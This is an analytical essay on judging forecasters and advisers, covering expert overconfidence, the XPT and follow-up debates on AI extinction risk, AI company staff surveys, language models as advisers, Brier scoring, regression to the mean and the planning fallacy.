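The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over roughly two decades and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules. The experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Journalists may prefer people who tell a clear story without qualifications, or attention may make people more confident. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, and it may differ between political commentators and engineers.

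Organisers who can't check a forecaster's record often ask her to rate her own expertise. Tichy's *The over-optimism among experts in assessment and foresight* (2004) draws on a large Austrian exercise that surveyed experts about future technologies in repeated rounds. The people who rated their own expertise highest were the most optimistic. Tichy attributes this to their involvement in the field and to underestimating how hard it is to turn an invention into something people use. Self-selection could produce the same pattern, since people who doubt a technology are less likely to spend their careers on it.

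An organiser who gives extra weight to self-declared experts will therefore tend to get a more optimistic forecast, though not always a worse one. A gap between two groups of experts doesn't show which is right, and leaders of AI companies were the main exception to the underestimates Todd found.

### Experts and superforecasters on AI risk

The XPT, the tournament on global catastrophes, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and half were experts, so the two groups had different claims to authority. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments before settling on their answers.

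The organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 any time soon, they scored long-range questions by how well each person predicted the other participants' forecasts. This gave people a reason to learn what the other side believed, but no reason to change their own forecasts to match.

According to Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' final median forecast was a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts' was 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds during the tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

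In comments on that announcement, several participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from a team of "mostly anonymous usernames" and no longer remembering the details of the question clearly when it arrived. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views.

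The institute's follow-up in April and May 2023 removed some of these obstacles. In it, 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking, partly in video calls. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the concerned group had eleven domain experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

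The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports how the median forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 changed. The institute defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover.

| Group | Forecast at the start | Forecast at the end | Weight of advice, in percentage points | Weight of advice, in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
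| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The last two columns treat each group's first median as advice to the other. In percentage points, the concerned group looks far more open-minded than the sceptics. On a log odds scale, where going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 counts about as much as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, both groups barely moved. By either measure, the weight each group gave the other's median is well below the usual 0.39. Even these weights probably overstate the effect of the debate, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

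Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. They also mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

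Both groups also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Authority may still affect forecasts of AI risk. Each side had its own credentials and so had little reason to defer to the other, and neither has been clearly more accurate on the XPT questions that have resolved so far. The two sides also started extremely far apart. A sceptic at 0.1% who hears 25% may reasonably doubt the adviser, as the forecaster in the earlier example did when she heard 60 years.

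Authority may have more influence within each camp. For both groups, one of the most informative future events was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks people would mainly take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, rather than follow it for social reasons. Even so, if a few respected sceptics changed their minds, that might persuade other sceptics more than months of argument with the opposing side would.

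### A talk on extinction

People who haven't formed a firm opinion may respond differently. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

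About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match before-and-after answers for 89 of them. Respondents chose among seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

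| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern fits Yaniv's finding that knowledgeable people discount advice more, but the bottom row is weak evidence because it rests on two people who lowered their estimates. Respondents also rated their own knowledge only after the event, when an hour on the subject might have changed how much they thought they had known.

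Kestin and Soares describe no control group, so the survey can't show how much people would have changed their answers after a different talk, or simply on being asked twice. Some respondents may have felt they ought to report a higher figure after hearing the case for one. The researchers were also the speaker and the moderator, and their audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Even if the event did cause the change, the survey can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from that of his standing as an author.

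The audience also became more confident, especially the newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people really updated their beliefs. It may be, but greater confidence doesn't show that the new beliefs were more accurate. The students in Zurich also became more confident, but the group's accuracy didn't improve significantly.

### Company staff as advisers

People who work at AI companies know things that outsiders don't, but they also have a stake in what outsiders believe. Listeners judge advisers on both competence and motives, so they have reason to trust these employees' knowledge but doubt their motives.

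In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published a comparison of its staff's expectations with the public's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The figures come from August surveys of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. In a second public survey in September, 44% expected such a discovery. Staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while US workers expected it to be able to do 28% of theirs.

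Anthropic's staff have some private knowledge about automation that survey respondents in other industries can only guess at. They often get to try models before release, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report on the survey. It quotes Anthropic's head economist, Peter McCrory, who says the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

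Anthropic's staff also have a real interest in predicting rapid progress. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion, and TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* notes that the value of AI companies depends largely on what people expect future models to do. Staff could be sincere and still be biased. People who expected rapid progress were more likely to join the company, and they now work with colleagues who expect it too. Their errors are therefore correlated, and their 1,334 answers may carry no more information than a handful of independent ones.

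TecnoAndroid argues that inside knowledge can't explain the gap, because it should also make the two groups disagree about what AI can do today. They largely agree about that. For example, about a quarter of each group think that a current system could design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. They disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve.

This argument is suggestive but not decisive, since staff may have private knowledge about the pace itself. Someone who has watched several generations of unreleased models knows more about the trend than someone who has tried one chatbot. The gap is also smaller among people with more experience of AI. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it and 96% of respondents at Anthropic. The remaining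 difference could come from knowledge, self-selection or interest, and the surveys can't separate them.

A listener can give different weights to an adviser's forecasts on different subjects. Anthropic's staff know most about how their own jobs are changing. They have no obvious advantage in forecasting the whole economy, yet their answers imply US growth of 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the public's answers. It would be reasonable to move a good way towards their view of how their jobs are changing, and much less towards their view of economic growth.

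The public may well give little weight to what AI companies say. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* covers an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, in which only 15% trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about how to build and deploy AI. Such distrust is a sensible defence against sales talk, but people who apply it to everything the companies report will also miss real information.

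### AI systems as advisers and as advised

AI systems now give forecasting advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less, which made their forecasts less accurate.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model assistant to consult. They instructed one version of the assistant to forecast like a superforecaster and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used an older model that gave no numerical predictions. Both newer assistants made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group's.

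Surprisingly, deliberately bad advice helped about as much as good advice. People may have ignored the assistant's numbers and used its background information, or even the biased, overconfident version may have drawn on more information than they had. One unusual question also affected the comparison. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

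Newer work suggests that people can't be relied on to filter out bad advice. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human try to talk people into particular quiz answers. The model persuaded more people than the humans did, both toward right answers, which made quiz takers more accurate, and toward wrong ones, which made them less accurate. A persuasive adviser therefore helps a group only if it is usually right, and a fluent model may sound just as sure when it is wrong.

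Advice can also improve a model's forecasts. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude 2 make forecasts, showed them the median forecast of a human crowd, and let them revise. Their accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but a plain average of the model's first forecast and the human median would have been more accurate still. People, too, would often do better by averaging their own estimate with the advice than by deciding for themselves how much weight to give it. Both models are now several generations old, and an equal split may no longer be best as models improve.

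If many members of a panel consult the same model, they will adopt its mistakes. The 2024 experiment with human forecasters tested for a loss of diversity and didn't consistently find one, though its six questions may be too few to tell. Using different models might not help much, since their errors are also correlated. As with human advice, a panel can limit the damage by having members write down their own forecasts before they consult a model.

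## How much a track record should count

A title or a confident manner is at best an indirect sign of accuracy. A panel that has its members' past forecasts can check accuracy directly and give more weight to the people who did well. To do that, it needs a way to score forecasts and must judge how much of a good score was luck.

### The Brier score

The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score. In the version that Atanasov and Himmelstein use in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023), it is twice the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who says 80%:

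**the event happens: 2 × (0.8 − 1)² = 0.08**

**the event doesn't happen: 2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 1.28**

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong scores 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.32 if she says so, and 0.40 if she claims to be certain it will happen.

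In the second year of the Good Judgment Project, random guessing would have scored 0.53 and the best superforecaster, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. These scores mean little unless we know how hard the questions were, because anyone can score close to 0 by answering only questions about very unlikely events. Researchers therefore compare each forecaster with others who answered the same question and express the difference in standard deviations.

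### How much of a good score lasts

Whoever finishes first in a large field has probably been lucky as well as skilled, and the luck won't repeat. People picked for an unusually good score therefore tend to do less well next time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The best guess about a forecaster's next score lies somewhere between her past score and the average:

**expected score = average score + *r* × (past score − average score)**

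Here *r* is the reliability of the score, meaning the correlation between people's scores on one set of questions and their scores on a similar set. Suppose the average score is 0.40 and one forecaster got 0.20. If *r* is 0.65, she should expect 0.27 next time. If *r* is 0.4, she should expect 0.32, which reduces her lead over the average by more than half.

Atanasov and Himmelstein collected estimates of *r* from several studies. The year-to-year figure of 0.65 comes from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, as reported by AI Impacts.

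| What researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, random halves of the questions each person answered | 0.74 |
| Good Judgment Project, accuracy in one year and the next | 0.65 |
| Good Judgment Project, rank by Brier score in one season and the next | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Good Judgment Project, rank by prediction-market earnings in one season and the next | 0.25 and 0.18 |
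| Tetlock's political experts, calibration on short-range and long-range questions | 0.53 |
| Tetlock's political experts, calibration inside and outside their specialty | 0.39 |

The first figure is high partly because both halves come from the same period, when a person's effort stays much the same, but volunteers may lose interest between seasons. A panel choosing members for next year should rely on the season-to-season figures for probability forecasts, which suggest counting roughly 40% to 65% of a forecaster's past lead.

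About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row, despite expectations that they would regress to the mean. But the project had put them on elite teams after their first good year, so their later scores partly reflect the benefits of teamwork.

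The number of questions matters a great deal. If a set of *n* similar questions has reliability *r*ₙ and a single question has reliability *r*₁, then:

**_r_ₙ = *n* × *r*₁ / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*₁)**

Each half in the first row of the table had about 21 questions, which implies that a single question has a reliability of only about 0.12. The reliability would be 0.35 for four questions, 0.57 for ten and 0.93 for a hundred. So if a forecaster beat her peers on four questions, we should expect her to keep only about a third of her lead, even if the questions were unrelated.

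Without a track record, organisers have to rely on weaker signs of accuracy. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis of 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters, people who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate (a correlation of 0.32), as were people with higher scores on intelligence tests (0.27). Self-rated expertise (0.00) and an advanced degree (0.01) had almost no correlation with accuracy. The strongest of these predictors was distance from the group's consensus (0.60 on separate questions), with people who stayed closer to the consensus usually more accurate. Organisers can measure that distance years before an outcome is known, which is useful for long-range forecasts, but only if the consensus is roughly right. If most of a panel underestimates how fast a technology will advance, the measure gives worse scores to the few members who don't.

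### When a correct bold forecast counts against someone

Most listeners don't have a record of forecasters' scores, but they remember who predicted a crash or a breakthrough when nobody else did. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement.

Suppose 100 people forecast each year whether something extreme will happen. Twenty of them always say yes, and the other 80 say yes 5% of the time, roughly at random. When the extreme event does happen, 24 people have predicted it: the 20 who always say yes and 4 of the others. The people who always say yes are a fifth of the group but 83% of those who were right. Counting only people who predicted two such events in a row raises their share to about 99%.

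This holds even if the 80 careful forecasters are skilled. If they can call half of the extreme events that happen, 40 of them will be right about a given event, along with the 20 who always say yes. Two-thirds of the people who called it are then skilled, down from 80% of the original group, so a correct call still lowers the chance that the caller is skilled. A hit on its own can't favour the careful forecaster, because nobody calls more of the extreme events than someone who predicts one every year. False alarms separate the two types, because someone who said no in a quiet year can't be one of the 20 who always say yes.

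Some people react too strongly to whatever they have just learned, and in Denrell and Fang's model this can make them better than careful forecasters at predicting extreme outcomes. Suppose a piece of evidence points to growth 50% above normal but is weak and deserves a weight of only 0.2. A careful forecaster predicts growth 10% above normal, while one who gives the evidence a weight of 0.8 predicts 40%. In the rare year when growth is 40% above normal, the second forecaster looks brilliant. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who use all the available information seldom predict extremes, because extremes are rare.

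The field evidence comes from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of about 50 economists. Denrell and Fang took forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average (Keohane, 2011, *That guy who called the big one?*). Economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The one with the most correct extreme calls (six) missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others (interview with Denrell, 2013, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*). Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, ranked first for 2005. He had raised his growth and inflation forecasts after visiting a maker of $250 jeans that couldn't keep up with demand, reasoning that there must be money around. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

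The data cover only three years and one small group, though Denrell and Fang got similar results in two laboratory experiments. They define ability as average accuracy over a wide range of forecasts, but a client who mainly fears one rare disaster might reasonably put up with many false alarms to get a warning of it.

The Brier score penalizes false alarms, but it can take years for those penalties to show in a forecaster's average. If an event happens once in twenty years, an alarmist who says 90% every year averages 1.54, while someone who says 5% every year averages about 0.10. In the year the event happens, the alarmist scores 0.02 and the other forecaster scores 1.81, so anyone who saw only that year would wrongly rank the alarmist higher. The same mistake is a risk when judging forecasters by their record on AI between 2022 and 2026, because that period was short and eventful.

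### Geopolitical records and AI questions

Superforecasters earned the name mostly on geopolitical questions, and the median question in the Good Judgment Project stayed open for 81 days. The 60 superforecasters on the LEAP panel have the same kind of record, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. AI Impacts points out that this skill may not carry over to technology or to more distant events. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead.

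The XPT offers a direct test, since superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions in 2022 and 38 of the 172 have now resolved. Four concerned what AI would achieve on mathematics problems (MATH), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), questions about long texts (QuALITY), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

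| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups forecast poorly. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 1.91 and the experts' 8.6% gets 1.67, where 2 is the worst possible score. But the experts gave the actual outcome a higher probability on all four questions, so the superforecasters' track records didn't help on these questions.

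In climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. The experts had predicted more progress than the superforecasters in all six cases, so they were more accurate where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. Perhaps they understood AI well and hydrogen badly. It seems at least as likely that people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it, as Tichy found in Austria, and that this optimism happened to make the experts' AI forecasts more accurate.

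Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Both kinds of forecaster easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules.

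The institute had hoped to learn whose views on long-run risk deserved more trust, but it found no consistent link between short-run accuracy and forecasts of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. This is only weak evidence that no link exists, because a real but modest correlation would be hard to see if luck makes up a large part of the short-run scores. Still, the XPT results don't support the claim that accurate forecasters worry more about AI, or that they worry less. More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

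Neither AI experts nor forecasters have been consistently more accurate on AI questions. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, had professional forecasters predict scores on MATH and MMLU. Progress was much faster than they expected, and they underestimated it again in a second contest for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. In the XPT, however, superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts.

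### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A group with quite different views did better on benchmarks. The newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a website about AI progress, attracted 421 people to a survey about what would happen in 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and most of those with professional or academic experience in AI had five years of it or less. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

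| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
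| Americans who name computers or technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, but the forecast for revenue was only about half the true figure, and the one for public concern was three times too high. The survey had given a revenue baseline of $4.7 billion, which included an August figure for OpenAI, when the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The out-of-date baseline may have lowered the revenue forecasts, as may have happened with LEAP's question about time horizons. It can't explain the whole error, because the median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given only about $22 billion from the correct baseline.

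Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The true revenue fell inside only 58% of these ranges, compared with 87% for SWE-Bench Verified. The 58% figure doesn't prove overconfidence, because all 111 ranges were for the same number, and a surprising result would make many of them miss at once.

In this group, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored almost the same on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is plausible because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think HLMI is far off, if she believes benchmarks leave out most of what a job requires.

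The LEAP panel did worse than the AI Digest group. In August 2025, Todd, a member of the panel, forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts and superforecasters. AI reached 53% a year before that date. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

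Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts underestimated progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often split the difference between the faster trend and a return to the older one, which is ordinary shrinkage towards the average but was wrong in this case. He also thought in percentage points, when progress was steady on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

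According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies made the opposite mistake, but only slightly, as what they said would happen within six months took six to 18. When *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) came out in November 2025, the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were for far less progress than those leaders were predicting. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, was also a little too fast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated that events had moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They were judging their own project's work, but others can check some of the scenario's numbers, and some of those were too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

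Denrell and Fang's argument is a reason for caution about the company leaders' track record. Given their stake in AI, they might well have predicted fast progress in any year, and so would have been right whenever progress was fast. But they also came fairly close on the dates, which is harder to do by habitually predicting fast progress. We lack their predictions from slower years, which would help show whether they had such a habit. When AI next disappoints, people who have always predicted that it would should likewise be judged on what they said in other years.

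### A date of 2054 for an open problem

The ESPAI researchers hoped from the start that outcomes would show which experts to trust. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, notes that respondents expected AI to reach many of the milestones within ten years, so those forecasts would test the experts' reliability.

The researchers' forecasts have been furthest off so far in mathematics. Todd reports that their median estimate in the December 2024 survey was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

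Nearly everyone else also underestimated the pace of progress. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. Their question was stricter, since it required the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, but their date was still almost twenty years earlier than the researchers'. People who publish at leading AI venues had no visible advantage here over a handful of amateurs.

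A median of 2054 leaves a 50% chance of an earlier solution, so one early solution can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. But the miss fits the pattern on FrontierMath and at the Olympiad, where forecasters also expected slower progress than occurred.

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did predict the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but Denrell and Fang warn against promoting one forecaster and ignoring another because of a single result like this. A fair comparison would need all the other forecasts both men have made, including the unremarkable ones.

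### How far the AI record reaches

The four AI outcomes in the XPT show how easily a short track record can look like a long one. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. Someone who had trusted both groups equally beforehand would then be 98% sure that the experts had the better view of AI progress.

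Multiplying treats the four outcomes as independent, but the advances that made AI good at MATH also made it better at Olympiad problems. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, four sources with a correlation of 0.5 carry as much information as 1.6 independent ones. As a rough correction, that lowers the odds from 65 to 1 to about 5 to 1. With a correlation of 0.9, they would be about 3 to 1. Those odds are a good reason to listen to the experts about next year's benchmarks while still asking the superforecasters.

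The dozens of benchmark forecasts from 2025 and 2026 all cover one period, in which AI progress sped up, so anyone who leaned towards fast progress did well on nearly all of them. If progress slows in 2028, the same lean will produce many wrong forecasts. Records from several periods would help to separate people who can tell when a trend will change from people who always expect the same thing, but hardly any exist for current AI systems.

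Benchmark scores also differ from effects on the economy. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real AI research, so a high score doesn't mean that AI can do the research by itself. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. But revenue, which is also a real economic quantity, grew faster than even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey expected. A forecaster with an excellent record on benchmarks therefore deserves some trust about the next benchmark, less about revenue, and very little about when machines could do every job.

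People who share a good record can still disagree about what comes next. Lifland and Kokotajlo both worked on *AI 2027*. In August 2026 they forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, assuming progress goes as fast as technically possible. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of it happening by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance by October 2070.

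An organiser who corrects a panel's forecast, instead of choosing among its members, risks correcting errors the members have already fixed, because they have seen the results too. If LEAP's forecasts have been too slow several times running but its members have since adjusted, shifting the next forecast earlier will make it too fast. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025. Before adjusting the long-range forecasts, the organiser can check whether the panel's most recent short-range ones are still too slow. The spring forecasts for METR's time horizon suggest that they were.

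## What warnings against optimism do

An organiser who doesn't want to alter a panel's forecasts can warn its members instead. For technology forecasts, the usual warning is against optimism. A committee in Israel received a very clear warning of this kind in the 1970s.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked the members to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls that the answers ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought this team was slightly below average. After a few minutes of discussion, the members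 carried on as before. They finished the book eight years later, by which time Kahneman had left the team, and nobody ever used it.

The private ballot stopped the members from copying each other, but they all worked from the same plan and the same two finished chapters, so their errors were correlated anyway. Fox's own estimate was as optimistic as the rest, although he knew how the other teams had done. He didn't connect that knowledge with his forecast until Kahneman asked him to. Once he had, the group heard a much worse forecast and still didn't change its plans. A warning can therefore fail to change the forecast, or change the forecast and fail to change the decision. (Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, so the story isn't evidence that outside views are usually that good.)

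### Optimism about one's own work

Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this kind of mistake the planning fallacy in 1979. It is the confident belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five studies of it. In the first, students close to finishing an honours thesis expected to need another 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Their average estimate if everything went as badly as possible was 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished even by then.

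The students thought these dates were realistic. In the second study, they were 74% sure of finishing their academic projects by their predicted dates, but only 37% of the projects were finished by then. When other students thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the work, 3% about possible problems, and 1% about past problems. Students could remember being late when asked, but they gave more temporary and specific reasons for their own delays than for their friends'. A student who blames a broken printer for her last late essay has no reason to expect the next one to be late.

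In the fourth study, Buehler and colleagues tried to fix this. They gave students a one-hour computer assignment, due in one or two weeks, and asked when they would finish it. Some students first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. Others recalled this and also described how they might end up finishing the new assignment at their usual time. In the fifth study, outsiders predicted when the students given neither prompt would finish.

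| Who predicted | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss in either direction (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Students who recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Students who linked past work to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Outsiders shown the student's plans | 8.0 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Outsiders shown the student's past record | 8.8 | 6.8 | 2.7 |

Recalling the past had no effect by itself, just as Fox's knowledge had no effect until he applied it to the team. Linking the past to the task removed the optimism, but the typical prediction was no more accurate because overestimates had replaced some of the underestimates. The pessimistic thesis forecasts had the same problem.

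This might still help a group, since averaging cancels scattered errors. If the students had all been forecasting the same event, the mean forecast of those who made the link would have been off by about a tenth of a day, compared with 1.3 days for those with no prompt, even though the individual forecasts were no better.

The outsiders were too pessimistic, and the students would have made the same mistake if they had relied on their history. The students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but they finished this assignment several days early. An outside view can be too pessimistic when the new case is easier than the old ones.

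### Optimism in groups

Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005), in *Collaborative planning and prediction*, found that when people predicted when they would finish group projects, they were even more optimistic after discussing the prediction together than when they made it alone. The projects ranged from short laboratory tasks to large real ones. Discussion led people to concentrate on what would help them succeed. According to The Psychologist, their notes mentioned factors such as their own skill and their team-mates' apparent ability, and the researchers suggested that organisations might do better to collect individual forecasts and combine them.

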